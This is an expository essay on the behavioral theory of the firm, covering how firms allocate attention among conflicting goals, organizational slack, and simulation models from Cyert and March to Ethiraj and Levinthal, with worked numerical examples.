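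Under the survival rule, the order depends on the firm's circumstances, so a goal can gain priority even if its own results haven't changed. Gaba and Joseph cite a 2019 study of airlines by Gaba and Greve, who reasoned that an accident could put an airline that was already losing money out of business. Safety should therefore get more attention when profits are low, even though replacing aircraft is expensive and a struggling airline might be expected to delay it.

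A firm that works on the supposed cause can fix several shortfalls with one remedy. This is the only one of the four rules that takes the links between goals into account, but it works only if managers are right about those links. If the late deliveries actually come from an unreliable supplier, the firm will spend the quarter smoothing output while it continues to miss the other three goals. Mazzelli (2019), in *Causality rules*, treats a firm's goals as a hierarchy and argues that attention follows different rules under different performance conditions. If so, a firm might keep to a fixed order in ordinary years and turn to survival in bad ones.

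Managers also use cruder rules. *Managerial Allocation of Time and Effort* (Seshadri and Shapira, 2001) takes several from an earlier study of how design teams handle messages, including first in, first out; last in, first out; and picking at random. Taking problems in order of arrival gives every goal a turn if the firm solves problems as fast as they arrive. If managers always turn to the newest problem, an old one can go unsolved for years.

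### Radner and Rothschild's model

In "On the Allocation of Effort" (1975), the economists Roy Radner and Michael Rothschild asked how well a manager can do by always attending to whatever is going worst. Radner sets out a version of the model in *Satisficing*, a lecture based partly on that work. He calls the manager's rule "putting out fires".

The manager supervises several activities, each with a performance score that is a whole number. In every period he puts all his effort into one of them. That activity's score rises by u points on average, while the score of each activity he neglects falls by d points on average, and u and d can differ between activities. The changes are random but limited in size. They depend only on where he is putting his effort in that period, and the activities do not otherwise affect each other. The manager works on the activity with the lowest score. If several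 tie for lowest, he stays with his current activity if it is among them, and otherwise takes the first of them on his list. The activities survive if none of their scores ever falls to zero.

If the manager spends a share s of his time on an activity, its average change per period is

s·u − (1 − s)·d.

To keep it from declining he needs a share of at least d/(u + d). Adding up these minimum shares gives the time he needs just to hold everything steady. If the total is below one, he has time left over to improve things. Because he always helps whichever activity is lagging, all of them grow at the same average rate g in the long run. Setting the expression above equal to g for every activity, and requiring the shares to add up to one, gives

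g = [1 − Σ d/(u + d)] / Σ 1/(u + d),

where Σ means the sum over all the activities.

Radner states that if g is positive, the activities have a positive probability of surviving forever, provided that they all start above zero and that a neglected activity sometimes gets through a period without a loss. If g is zero or negative, he states, no rule gives them a chance of surviving forever. So if survival is possible under any rule, it is possible for a manager who puts out fires. The probability can still be small, however, and early bad luck can end an activity that would have done well later. In a simpler model with one activity, Radner shows that the chance of failure shrinks exponentially as the starting score rises.

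A manager could instead give each activity a fixed share of his effort. Suppose deliveries improve by 2 points a week when he attends to them, the factory's schedule improves by 5 points a week when he attends to it, and each declines by 1 point a week when he doesn't.

| Manager's rule | Time on deliveries | Time on schedule | Growth of deliveries | Growth of schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putting out fires | 2/3 | 1/3 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
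| Equal fixed shares | 1/2 | 1/2 | +0.5 | +2.0 |
| Fixed shares that favor the schedule | 1/4 | 3/4 | −0.25 | +3.5 |

Equal shares produce more total growth than putting out fires, 2.5 points a week against 2, because a manager who puts out fires spends most of his time on the activity that responds least to his efforts. But no rule can make the slower-growing activity grow faster in the long run than putting out fires does. The third rule produces more total growth than equal shares, though deliveries eventually fall to zero.

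A manager could match the growth in the first row by giving the two activities fixed shares of his attention, two thirds and one third. To work out those shares, though, he would have to know how fast each activity improves and declines. A manager who attends to whichever activity is worse only has to see which one that is, and he also responds to bad luck. Under fixed shares, deliveries get the same attention after a disastrous month as after a good one, and the two scores drift further apart.

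The model assumes no penalty for switching between activities, and a manager who puts out fires switches often, because as soon as the worst activity improves a little, another becomes the worst. According to Seshadri and Shapira, Rothschild showed in a separate 1975 paper that with a penalty for switching, putting out fires may no longer ensure survival, and the manager must stay with each activity longer.

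Seshadri and Shapira analysed this problem for a manager with one long-term project and several routine activities that keep interrupting it. Each interruption sets the project back by a fixed amount, since the manager has to recover his train of thought. In one version, he leaves a routine activity alone until it falls to a lower threshold, then works on it until it reaches an upper one. Some activities in their simulations gain 0.25 points per period with attention and lose 0.02 without it. If the thresholds are 1 point apart, such an activity interrupts the project once every 54 periods on average. If they are 10 points apart, it interrupts once every 540. Wider thresholds set the project back less often, but make the time between interruptions less predictable. The two-plan factory faces a similar choice. If it reviewed its plan once a year, it would spend $80,000 a year on changes instead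 of $320,000, but each department would have to work under the wrong plan for twelve months at a time.

### Repairs that undo each other, and goals that wait

In Radner and Rothschild's model, the activities conflict only because they need the same manager's time. Work on deliveries harms the factory's schedule only by taking the manager away from it. In the two-plan factory, the remedy for one goal directly harms the other, so more time and effort would not help. Radner remarks that people may settle conflicting goals by switching their attention between them, and that the results will not look like choices from one consistent ranking, but his model leaves out remedies that harm other activities.

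Gaba and Joseph describe a 2018 study by Hu and Bettis of three goals that car makers set for their products: safety, efficiency and reliability. All three depend on the same technology, so improving one may worsen or improve another. A stronger body, for instance, may protect passengers better but add weight and use more fuel. Hu and Bettis conclude that such links can cause severe confusion, because managers can no longer tell which change produced which result. This is worse than the trouble at the factory, where managers could trace each problem to the last change of plan if they looked. A car maker that has altered a dozen parts for three reasons may be unable to trace a problem to its cause.

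The mechanism can also fail because some goals never receive attention. Under a fixed priority order, attention passes down the list only when the top goal is satisfactory. In a long slump, when profit falls every year and its aspiration level adjusts too slowly, a firm that puts profit first may go for years without reaching the goals below it. Putting out fires avoids this, but it has a different weakness when there is too little time for everything. With two activities, Radner's result on equal growth also holds when g is negative, so both decline together, whereas a manager with a strict order of priority could have saved one of them.

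In Seshadri and Shapira's simulations, two routine activities leave the manager about 81% of his time for the long-term project, four leave him 62%, and eight leave him 23%. At that rate, twelve would take about 115% of his time. Hu (2012) noted in *A Behavioral Perspective on Attention Allocation Among Multiple Goals* that empirical studies had covered two goals at most. Cyert and March's firm, however, has five goals for price and output alone.

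Departments can also disagree about the order in which the firm attends to its goals. Gaba and Joseph criticize research on sequential attention for its strong assumption that a firm's priorities are stable and uncontested. This assumption is hard to reconcile with the rest of the theory, in which goals result from bargaining. A department that has won a commitment from the firm has good reason to bargain over how soon the firm will act on it. If departments fight over whose problem comes first, the conflict that sequential attention was supposed to avoid becomes a conflict over the order of goals.

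Managers may even disagree about whether there is a problem. A result can be better than last year's and worse than a competitor's, and managers responsible for a poor result tend to choose the comparison that makes them look better. In the two-plan factory, a production manager who wants to keep plan A could point out that customers waited 25 days last year and now wait only 20. If the others accept that comparison, nobody looks for a new plan.

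## How spare resources absorb conflict

The two-plan factory alternates because neither plan meets both levels. A plan that met both would probably cost more, so whether the firm can adopt one depends on its organizational slack, the resources left over after the payments needed to keep the coalition together. If a firm has $50 million a year available and could keep all its workers, managers, owners, suppliers and customers for $46 million, it has $4 million of slack.

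Sigerstad (2004), in *To What Extent Is Slack Conditioned on Munificence?*, quotes the 1963 book as saying that slack consists in "payments to members of the coalition in excess of what is required". Little of it need be cash in the bank. A firm may pay workers more than it would take to keep them, pay owners higher dividends than they would insist on, and charge customers less than they would be willing to pay. Executives may receive perks, and departments may add staff without bringing in enough revenue to cover them. Cyert and March thought that nearly everyone in a firm receives such payments at some time.

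Whether a payment counts as slack depends on what the recipient would do without it. An engineer's $5,000 bonus is slack if she would have stayed anyway; otherwise it is a necessary payment. The firm usually doesn't know which it is, and the engineer has a reason to say she would have left.

### How slack builds up and disappears

The payments needed to hold a coalition together depend on what its members expect, and their expectations lag behind the firm's results. Suppose the payments needed each year are the average of the previous year's needed payments and the previous year's resources, and the firm pays out any surplus instead of saving it. The figures are in millions of dollars.

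| Year | Resources | Payments needed | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 2 | 110 | 100 | 10 |
| 3 | 120 | 105 | 15 |
| 4 | 130 | 112.5 | 17.5 |
| 5 | 125 | 121.25 | 3.75 |
| 6 | 120 | 123.1 | −3.1 |

Slack builds up until year 4 because resources rise faster than demands. In year 5 resources fall by only $5 million, but slack falls by almost $14 million because demands are still catching up with the earlier growth in resources. The firm can get through that year by cutting the excess payments: it leaves vacancies unfilled, stops giving discounts and cancels the executives' perquisites. The coalition holds because everyone still gets enough to stay. In year 6 the firm has no excess left to cut and has to persuade somebody to settle for less.

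In a 1959 article, Cyert and March wrote that scarcity leads to renewed bargaining, and that the payments that grew most in good years are not necessarily cut most in bad years. A firm whose headquarters staff doubled during a boom may still cut the factory's training budget first.

Cyert and March also argued that slack slows the rise of expectations in good years. If a firm earns $12 million and spends $3 million of it on extra staff, it reports a profit of $9 million, and its owners come to expect that amount. When earnings before this spending fall to $9 million, the firm can let the extra staff go and still report a profit of $9 million.

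According to Gaba and Joseph, Cyert and March said that slack does not arise from "conscious intent". Sigerstad objects that somebody must decide to make each payment, and that an organization is not an unguided system. The two positions are compatible if managers choose the individual payments but not the total. For example, a manager who hires an assistant in a good year does so deliberately, but probably gives no thought to the reserve he is creating for the next slump.

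Sigerstad tested the cycle on car manufacturers and their suppliers, using accounting measures of slack. He found that munificence, the richness of resources in a firm's surroundings, explained little of the growth and decline of slack. A firm's earlier pattern of building up or running down slack predicted these changes much better. Some firms increased their slack in poor conditions or reduced it in good ones. A company might increase its slack in a slump, for example, by hiring because it fears a shortage of workers later.

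This counts against the simple claim that firms save in good times and spend in bad ones. It is weaker evidence against Cyert and March's mechanism, because slack in their account depends on the gap between resources and demands, and munificence measures only resources. A firm in a rich environment will have no slack if its members raise their demands as fast as its income grows.

### A third plan for the factory

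Suppose the factory has a plan C, which keeps the steady production of plan A and adds a stock of finished goods. The sales department ships from the warehouse, and the firm meets both of its levels. The stock costs $300,000 a quarter in storage, insurance and tied-up money. Whether the firm can afford it depends on its quarterly surplus, which is what remains after it makes the payments needed to keep the coalition together and before it spends anything on the stock or on changes of plan.

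| Quarter | Surplus | Plan | Goal the firm misses | What it spends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $400,000 | C | None | $300,000 on the stock |
| 2 | $400,000 | C | None | $300,000 on the stock |
| 3 | $100,000 | A | Delivery | $80,000 to change to B |
| 4 | $100,000 | B | Variation | $80,000 to change to A |
| 5 | $400,000 | C | None | $300,000 on the stock |

In the good quarters, the production manager and the sales manager both get what they want, and neither has to know what the other's demand costs. The firm needs no rate for trading one goal against the other, because it can pay for both. When the surplus drops to $100,000, it gives up the stock and the old alternation returns. (A real firm would sell the stock off first, so the late deliveries would begin some weeks after the money ran short.)

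The stock also steadies the firm's finances. After paying for it in quarter 1, the firm has $100,000 left. In quarter 3, with no stock to pay for, it again has $100,000 left before the cost of changing plans. The surplus has fallen by 75%. This has led to late deliveries and uneven output for the departments, but the owners have so far seen almost no effect.

A warehouse makes the two demands physically compatible, but slack can work in other ways. The firm could stay on plan B and pay the factory's workers a bonus for putting up with the busy weeks. It could also buy spare machines, so that a rush order no longer disrupts the schedule. *Distinguishing Useful and Wasteful Slack*, an article on measuring excess resources, mentions this last use. Slack helps to decouple activities, which reduces the information that has to pass between departments and so helps local rationality to work.

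### Waste or buffer

An economist might see the finished-goods stock as spending $1.2 million a year to avoid an argument. The textbook firm would decide what faster delivery was worth, choose plan A or plan B, and give the savings to its owners. If the firm can make and sell the same goods with fewer resources, the extra resources are waste unless they have some value of their own.

Williamson added a motive to this view in his chapter of the 1963 book. Managers' salaries and status often depend on the size of their departments, so they add posts and titles. Agency theorists, who study what happens when one person hires another whose interests differ and whose work is hard to observe, reached a similar conclusion and treat slack as a sign that the owners have lost control. They usually cite a 1976 article in which Michael Jensen and William Meckling argued that managers with spare resources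 may use them for themselves at the owners' expense.

Some economists, however, do not expect better control to eliminate slack. *Capital Rationing and Organizational Slack in Capital Budgeting* derives slack from differences in what people inside a firm want and know. Suppose a project will bring in $130,000 and will cost $80,000, $100,000 or $120,000, with equal probability. Only the division manager knows the cost, and he spends any excess budget on his own comfort. If headquarters sets the budget at $120,000, the project always goes ahead and headquarters gains $10,000. With a budget of $80,000, headquarters gains $50,000 a third of the time, an average of about $16,700. It does best with a budget of $100,000, gaining $30,000 two thirds of the time, an average of $20,000.

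With that budget, the manager has $20,000 of slack whenever the cost is $80,000. When the cost is $120,000, the firm abandons a project that would have returned about 8 percent, because headquarters is in effect demanding 30 percent. The example therefore has both slack and a shortage of funds, which the article notes often occur together in firms. Unlike in Cyert and March's firm, headquarters here has a single objective, and it tolerates slack because the manager knows something it doesn't.

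The Carnegie writers regard slack, or spare resources, as a buffer. A firm without it would have to reopen its bargains every time a large customer left or a machine broke down. They also think that slack pays for experiments. Pitelis (2006) recounts in *A Note on Cyert and March (1963) and Penrose (1959)* that the idea of problemistic search led Cyert and March to expect unsuccessful firms to innovate more than successful ones. The evidence available to them did not support this, so they added slack as another source of innovation. A successful firm can fund projects that it would reject if money were scarce, provided that some group in the firm backs them strongly.

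The economist Edith Penrose drew a stronger link between spare resources and innovation than Cyert and March did. In her 1959 book *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm*, she argued that a firm always has some unused resources, partly because people get quicker at their work as they learn. The firm is already paying for these resources, so a new use costs it almost nothing extra, and managers have a reason to look for one. Pitelis points out that slack in Cyert and March's theory only makes innovation possible. The group with the strongest backing may want to spend the slack on something else, such as a larger office.

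The factory's two camps could agree on every figure and still disagree about what would happen without the stock. If an owner could impose one plan and everyone would accept it, the stock would be an unnecessary expense. If the alternative is changing plans every quarter, which costs $320,000 a year, the stock costs $880,000 a year more. It is then worth buying only if it avoids at least that much in costs that a balance sheet doesn't show: quarrels, disrupted work and the risk of losing a manager or an important customer.

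### Slack, innovation and performance

Nohria and Gulati (1997), in *What is the optimum amount of organizational slack?*, describe two opposing views of how slack affects innovation. Opponents of slack claim that it weakens the incentive to innovate and encourages wasteful research, while proponents claim that it lets people try projects that might lead to something important.

Nohria and Gulati (1996), in *Is slack good or bad for innovation?*, proposed that more slack leads to more experimentation but also to less discipline over projects. They tested this on 264 functional departments of two multinational corporations and reported an inverted-U relationship, in which departments with a moderate amount of slack innovated most. Because the sample covers only two companies, it is poor evidence about how much slack is best for firms in general.

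Researchers usually look for such a curve by adding a squared term to a regression,

performance = b₀ + b₁·S + b₂·S²,

where S is the amount of slack. If b₁ is positive and b₂ is negative, performance rises with slack up to S = −b₁/(2b₂) and falls after that. Bradley (2010), in *The Importance of Slack for New Organizations Facing ‘Tough’ Environments*, reports that this squared term has gone some way towards reconciling the mixed results on slack and performance.

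It has not reconciled all of them. *Organizational slack*, a study of 529 Taiwanese high-technology companies from 1997 to 2005, found a U-shaped relationship, in which firms with little slack or a great deal did better than those in between. The relationship also varied with the firm's strategy. Vanacker, Zahra and Collewaert suggest that findings conflict because researchers have paid too little attention to a firm's environment, including its legal and political institutions. That is plausible, but if each result can have its own curve and explanation, the general theory doesn't predict very much.

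*Slack Resources and Firm Performance* (2004) is a meta-analysis that statistically combines results from 80 samples in 66 studies, with a total sample size of 54,249. It distinguishes three kinds of slack. Available slack is uncommitted resources, such as cash. Recoverable slack is already built into the firm's costs, such as excess overhead, and takes some effort to get back. Potential slack is money the firm could still raise from lenders or investors. All three were associated with better financial performance. A later meta-analysis, *How Competitive Action Mediates the Resource Slack–Performance Relationship* (2019), found that part of the association runs through firms' competitive behaviour, which suggests that slack helps partly because firms use it to compete.

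These averages count against the view that slack is only waste, but they don't show that slack improves performance. As Cyert and March noted, successful firms accumulate slack, so under their theory we would expect a positive correlation even if the extra resources had no effect.

### Why accounts measure slack poorly

Measuring slack as Cyert and March defined it requires knowing the least that each member of the coalition would accept. No firm publishes this, and most firms don't know it, so researchers use financial accounts. They often measure recoverable slack by overhead spending, and often measure potential slack by the ratio of debt to equity, reasoning that a firm with little debt can borrow more.

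In 1981, L. J. Bourgeois proposed an influential way to measure slack. *Distinguishing Useful and Wasteful Slack* describes him as inferring growth in slack from a rise in retained earnings, administrative expenses or working capital as a share of sales, or from a fall in dividend payouts or the ratio of debt to equity. His measure tracks money the firm has kept, whereas Cyert and March's definition largely concerns money it has paid out, so the two treat dividends in opposite ways. If a firm pays its owners more than they would insist on, the excess is slack by Cyert and March's definition, but Bourgeois's measure counts the higher payout as a loss of slack.

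Other forms of slack hardly show in the accounts. Generous wages are recorded simply as wages, and low prices show up as lower revenue. The factory's finished-goods stock would raise its working capital, so a researcher would rightly count it as slack. But a factory that made goods nobody wanted would also have a full warehouse, and its accounts might look much the same.

A firm can move slack off its books and still be able to use it. Sigerstad found that car manufacturers' inventories were shrinking while their suppliers' inventories were growing. He suggests that the manufacturers were moving this slack to firms they could influence through contracts, since they could then call on the parts without the poor return on assets that comes from owning them. Cyert and March counted suppliers as members of the coalition, so by their definition it isn't clear that the manufacturers had reduced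 their slack.

*Distinguishing Useful and Wasteful Slack* proposes a different kind of measure, based on whether a firm could have had the same output and the same spare resources for less money. Suppose a worker costs $1,000 a week and a machine costs $2,000, and a firm can produce a certain output in two ways. The cheaper way takes 10 workers and 5 machines and costs $20,000. The other takes 14 workers and 4 machines and costs $22,000.

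- A firm with 12 workers and 6 machines spends $24,000. It could be using the cheaper method with 2 workers and 1 machine to spare, so the method classes none of its spending as waste.
- A firm with 15 workers and 4 machines spends $23,000. It has too few machines for the cheaper method, so it must be using the other one with 1 worker to spare. The cheaper method with 1 spare worker would cost $21,000, so $2,000 of its spending is waste, and the remaining 91 percent may be useful.

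The firm that spends less is the one with the waste. The method improves on treating all slack as one quantity, but it counts spare workers and machines as useful unless it can show that they are waste. It can identify spending that achieved nothing, but it can't show that the rest reduced conflict between departments. It also assumes that a firm trades off profit and slack consistently, which Cyert and March's firm does not do.

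### Whether slack actually reduces conflict

Most of this research concerns innovation and profit rather than whether slack absorbs conflict. Gaba and Joseph noted in 2023 that studies showing slack raises research spending usually don't refer directly to conflict. The closest point in their review is the idea that projects with different goals can coexist when competition for resources is less intense, for which they cite a 2017 study by Kuusela and colleagues. Coexisting projects are consistent with less conflict, but a count of projects doesn't measure how often the people running them fight.

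A correlation between slack and harmony would not show that slack reduces conflict, because success could produce both. A firm that is meeting all its goals has money to spare and few missed goals to argue about. A better test would follow departments through a change in resources unrelated to their disputes, such as an unexpected tax refund, and record complaints, appeals to top management and resignations before and after. Contrary to Cyert and March, conflict might increase with a surplus, since departments could fight over the extra money.

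The theory has a further gap, which Gaba and Joseph identify. Cyert and March did not specify when a firm will use its slack to keep the peace and when it will use it to innovate. If the factory has $400,000 to spare, it can keep its finished-goods stock or put the money into developing a new product, but it can't afford to put $300,000 into each. A researcher who finds that slack raised research spending may therefore be looking at money that did not go towards reducing conflict. (A department whose favourite project got the money might disagree.)

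Pitelis expects a firm to use slack to ease conflict when its members' interests are antagonistic and it faces little competition from other firms. He expects it to innovate when relations inside the firm are more cooperative and competition is intense. He also expects a successful firm to innovate if it sees good opportunities ahead, and to spend on defending its market position if it sees few.

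These proposals fit the oligopolies that Cyert and March started with. Pitelis gives company examples consistent with the proposals, but examples chosen to illustrate a proposal are a weak test of it. A stronger test would require measuring how antagonistic a firm's departments are, and Pitelis acknowledges that concepts such as excess resources and conflict within the firm remain difficult to measure.

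## Computer models of firms with several goals

In a computer model, unlike in a real firm, a programmer sets the amounts of conflict and excess resources and can check them at any moment. Writing a program also forces a theorist to turn a general statement, such as that a firm looks for a remedy near the symptom, into exact rules for where the firm looks first, how much it can hope to find there, and when it gives up.

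### Two firms in the can industry

In *Models in a behavioral theory of the firm*, Cyert, Feigenbaum and March (1959) modeled a duopoly, a market with two sellers, as a computer program. Feigenbaum had presented the model to the American Economic Association in December 1958. *Historical Roots of the A Behavioral Theory of the Firm Model* describes the duopoly model in the 1963 book as arguably the first computational model to build organizational concepts into a substantial theory.

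Their example was the American can industry. In *The American Can Case*, Flath (1980) names American Can and Continental Can as the industry's two major firms through the first half of the twentieth century. Using American Can's accounts for 1936, Time magazine put the company's sales at $185 million in a market of about $375 million. Its share was just under half, down from nine-tenths nearly forty years earlier.

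In each period, a firm in the model goes through these steps.

1. It forecasts what its rival will do, what customers will buy and what its own costs will be.
2. It works out the profit that these forecasts allow and compares it with its profit goal. If the profit is high enough, it goes straight to step 6.
3. If the profit is too low, it re-examines its costs and looks for savings.
4. If the profit is still too low, it re-examines demand and looks for ways to sell more.
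5. If that fails too, it lowers the profit goal.
6. It chooses its output.

Suppose the price of a crate of cans, in dollars, is 10 minus the two firms' combined output in millions of crates. The firm expects its rival to produce 3 million crates, so it expects a price of 7 − q if it produces q million. Each crate costs it $3 to make, and its profit goal is $5 million.

| Stage | Expected price | Cost per crate | Highest profit in the forecast | Goal of $5m met? |
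|---|---|---|---|---|
| First forecast | 7 − q | $3.00 | $4.00m | No |
| After re-examining costs | 7 − q | $2.70 | $4.62m | No |
| After re-examining demand | 7.3 − q | $2.70 | $5.29m | Yes |

The firm never reaches step 5, because any output between about 1.8 million and 2.8 million crates is now expected to yield at least $5 million. If the second look at demand had raised the expected price by less than about 17 cents, the firm would have had to lower its goal.

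A textbook firm would have saved the 30 cents a crate whatever its forecast. This firm finds the saving only because its forecast fell short of its goal. With a goal of $4 million, it would have kept spending the money, which is how slack survives in good years. Re-estimating demand is riskier, because managers who need a better forecast may persuade themselves that demand is higher than it is. If customers pay no more than the firm first expected, an output of 2.3 million crates earns $4.6 million, and the firm misses its goal.

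### What a match with the record can prove

A program of this kind can produce a history of market shares and profits to compare with the real one. Even a close match would be fairly weak evidence, because the can industry's history is easy to imitate. A model without goals or managers could simply have American Can lose about 1.5 percent of its remaining share each year. Over forty years, its share would fall from nine-tenths to just under half. This model needs only one number besides the starting share.

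The program needs many more numbers. For each firm, the programmer has to set how quickly it corrects its forecasts, how much it can save when it re-examines costs, how much more demand it can find, and how its profit goal moves. Two firms therefore require at least eight numbers, not counting those that describe the market and the firms' starting positions. A programmer who chooses them after seeing the record can match a smooth decline in many ways. A stronger test would be to fix the numbers using the first twenty years and then predict the next twenty. One could also test the program's steps by checking whether the companies looked for savings mainly in years when their forecasts fell short.

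A more basic problem for anyone interested in conflict is that the firm in these six steps has only a profit goal. A good match could support problemistic search and adjustable goals, but it could not show that several goals were in conflict, since the program would run the same way if everyone in the firm agreed.

### Pricing in a department store

The department-store model in the 1963 book predicts much smaller decisions. Cyert and March treat output and price separately and test the detailed models, so a reader can see which part of the procedure succeeds or fails. A single department also sets a great many prices, which gives the model far more chances to be wrong than the slow decline of one company's market share would.

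Suppose a buyer for the store adds two thirds to the cost of each item and rounds to the nearest price ending in 95 cents. An item that costs $9.00 comes to $15.00 and sells for $14.95. One that costs $10.00 comes to $16.67 and sells for $16.95. Anyone who knows the rule and the supplier's invoice can predict the price to the cent, without knowing anything about customers or competitors.

If such predictions came true for nearly every item, it would be hard to deny that the buyer was following the rule. The reason for the rule would still be open. Suppose that a 1 percent rise in an item's price always reduces the quantity sold by about 2.5 percent. Economists call 2.5 the elasticity of demand, and the price that maximizes profit is then

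price = cost × 2.5 / (2.5 − 1) = cost × 1.67.

This is the buyer's rule, apart from the rounding. A store that maximized profit could have calculated the markup once and given it to its buyers as a rule of thumb. But the same markup could also have come from bargaining in a store with unresolved conflicts, which then kept it because nobody wanted to reopen the question.

The two explanations predict different prices when conditions change. If customers become more sensitive to price, raising the elasticity to 3, the best markup drops to 50 percent. A store that maximizes profit then lowers its prices, while a buyer who follows a rule keeps adding two thirds until unsold stock piles up or sales fall below the department's goal, and only then marks things down. A researcher can therefore learn more from the timing of price changes than from ordinary prices, no matter how many of those the model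 predicts exactly.

Late markdowns by one buyer would be evidence only of problemistic search in one department. Finding unresolved conflict would require looking at several goals together. If a buyer cuts prices to clear the shelves in March, raises them in June to restore the profit margin, and has full shelves again by September, the goals are probably inconsistent and nobody is weighing them against each other. Correctly predicted prices don't show this unless someone also records which goal prompted each change.

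### Changing one routine at a time

Unlike the 1959 steps, the duopoly model in the 1963 book includes a routine for setting prices when the firm's goals conflict, so researchers can change how firms handle conflict and observe the effects. In *A Modified Simulation of Cyert, Feigenbaum, and March's Duopoly Model*, Tuckman and Holmblad (1972) varied managers' rules of thumb and the state of the economy to see how these affected a firm's market share and profit goals. *Extending the Cyert-March Duopoly Model*, published in 2000, looked more closely at the firm's internal workings. It simulated competition between two firms that differed in only one routine, and made one of them quicker to react.

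The study did this separately for three routines:

- the response to pressure for more production;
- the adjustment of price when the firm's goals conflict;
- the first adjustment of price after the firm misses its profit goal.

It then compared the firms on four organizational measures (quasi-resolution of conflict, avoidance of uncertainty, problem-driven search and learning) and four economic ones (profit, price, market share and cost). Small changes in a routine had complicated effects on both sets of measures. The main result was that firms that did badly on the organizational measures also did badly on the economic ones. Quicker reactions led to higher costs, partly through the slack and pressure tracked in the model.

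The two-plan factory explains the higher costs, since it pays for a change of plan every time it reacts. The main result is harder to interpret. The firms differed in only one routine, so that routine must ultimately cause any lasting difference between them, but the experiment does not separate the effect of conflict on profit from the effect of profit on conflict. In this theory, a firm that earns too little has more missed goals to deal with, so low profits and poor scores for handling conflict would tend to occur together whichever came first.

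The same paper compared the simulated industry with eight "stylized facts", broad patterns that economists have found in real markets with few sellers. The model matched five, partly matched two, and failed to match one. This is a respectable result, since nobody designed the program around that list. It doesn't establish that conflict within firms produces the five patterns, because some of them might appear in any market with two sellers. Testing that would require running the same market without the behavioural parts. *When behavior matters* (2008) set up such a comparison, using a version that kept the economic parts of the model but had the firms choose between cooperative and non-cooperative strategies, as in game theory. If two such versions lead to similar prices, economists can't tell from prices alone which kind of firm set them.

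### Jensen's objection

Even if firms do behave like this, it may be a bad way to run them. Michael Jensen, the agency theorist, argued in 2001 that maximizing along several dimensions at once is "logically impossible" unless they always rise and fall together, as profit in dollars and profit in cents do. He wrote that a manager told to maximize profit, market share and growth has no way to make a reasoned decision, and that the firm will suffer for it in competition.

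Jensen's logic is sound. In the earlier table of four plans, plan A had the highest profit and plan D the highest sales, so no choice could maximize both. But Cyert and March's firm requires only a minimum of each, and plans B and C both provide that. Jensen's argument shows that a manager needs more than a list of things to maximize. A common scale would be enough, and so would a set of minimum levels with a rule for what to do when no plan meets them all.

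In *Hoping for A to Z While Rewarding Only A*, Ethiraj and Levinthal (2009) begin by contrasting Jensen's argument with how companies measure their own performance. They cite a 2002 account by Marshall Meyer in which firms commonly have fifty or sixty top-level performance measures. They argue that even if every employee wanted only to increase the value of the firm's future cash flows, a salesperson couldn't work out how one telephone call would affect that value, and neither could a chemist deciding which molecule to synthesize next. Firms therefore set intermediate goals, such as a number of calls or patents, and hope that meeting them will achieve the final goal.

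In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom proposed a remedy for part of this problem. They showed that employees move their effort towards whatever the firm can measure most accurately, and suggested putting the easily measured tasks into one job with strong incentives and the others into another job with weak ones. Ethiraj and Levinthal object that this works only if each action affects one goal. For example, a teacher who encourages discussion in class may help students to think through a problem but also lose the thread of the lesson. Both effects come from the same decision, so they cannot be split between two jobs.

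### Twenty-four decisions and up to eight goals

In Ethiraj and Levinthal's simulation, a firm consists of 24 decisions, six in each of four departments. Each decision has two possible settings. The firm has between one and eight goals. Every decision contributes to every goal, and the program draws each contribution at random between 0 and 1. The firm's performance on a goal is the average of the 24 contributions to it, and its overall score is the average over all its goals. A firm that has made no improvements scores about 0.5.

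The researchers took the design from the NK model, which biologists developed to study how genes interact. In a "simple" organization, a decision's contribution depends only on its own setting. In a "complex" one, it also depends on the settings of other decisions, much as the value of telephoning strangers depends on whether the firm has bought a good list of customers. Their complex organization has 120 such links, an average of five per decision. In most of the comparisons, 90 links are within departments and 30 are between them.

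In each period, managers try changing one randomly chosen decision. They keep the change if it improves at least one goal and makes none worse. Because the contributions are random fractions, ties are rare, and in practice a change has to improve every goal. The researchers ran each experiment for 250 periods and repeated it 250 times.

Suppose a change would raise one decision's contribution to sales from 0.3 to 0.8 and reduce its contribution to profit from 0.6 to 0.5. The average of the two would rise from 0.45 to 0.65. The managers reject the change anyway, because profit would fall and they have no way of deciding whether the extra sales are worth the lost profit.

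For a simple organization, one can calculate the result without a computer. A change is equally likely to help or harm each goal, so the chance that it helps all G of them is (½)^G. When it does, it adds ⅓ to the decision's contribution to each goal on average, because ⅓ is the average distance between two random numbers from 0 to 1. Once the managers have adopted such a change they never reverse it, since that would harm every goal. After enough periods, the firm's average score is therefore

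½ + ⅓ · (½)^G.

| Number of goals | Chance that a change improves all of them | Average number of changes adopted, out of 24 | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2 | 12 | 0.667 |
| 2 | 1 in 4 | 6 | 0.583 |
| 4 | 1 in 16 | 1.5 | 0.521 |
| 8 | 1 in 256 | 0.09 | 0.501 |

The simulation results are consistent with these figures. Ethiraj and Levinthal report a final score of about 0.66 with one goal, about 0.58 with two, and no improvement with eight. By the same calculation, only about one firm in eleven with eight goals has any change available that its managers would accept. The firm stays where it started because each manager can give a good reason for rejecting every proposal, not because of the confusion Jensen predicted.

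Complex organizations show the same pattern. With one, two or four goals, they do slightly better than simple ones, because the links between decisions sometimes move a firm out of a poor arrangement it would otherwise have kept. With eight goals, neither kind improves.

### One goal, divided goals and goals in turn

The researchers then tried three ways of showing managers fewer of the firm's goals. In the first, which they call goal myopia, the whole firm works on only one goal throughout. In the second, each department works on its own goal, or on two goals when the firm has eight. In the third, the whole firm works on one goal at a time and changes to another on a fixed timetable, every 63 periods with four goals and every 32 with eight. The second roughly corresponds to local rationality and the third to sequential attention. In all three cases, the firm had the complex structure and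 the researchers scored it on all of its goals.

All three approaches do better than trying to improve everything at once. They perform about equally well with four goals, but the division among departments works best with eight. The improvements are modest, however. A firm that did nothing would score 0.5, and the final scores all fall between 0.48 and 0.56.

Ignoring most goals helps because a manager who checks only one goal finds that about half of all proposals are improvements. The changes he adopts are as likely to help the other goals as to hurt them, so the firm gains on one goal and on average loses nothing on the rest. When managers considered two, three or four of the eight goals, scores were lower than with one goal, but not by a statistically significant amount. Ethiraj and Levinthal also describe related work by Michael Cohen (1984), in which managers who pursued their departments'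 goals outperformed managers who pursued the goal of the whole organization. A proposal that has to satisfy fewer demands is easier to find, so the departments had more proposals to choose from.

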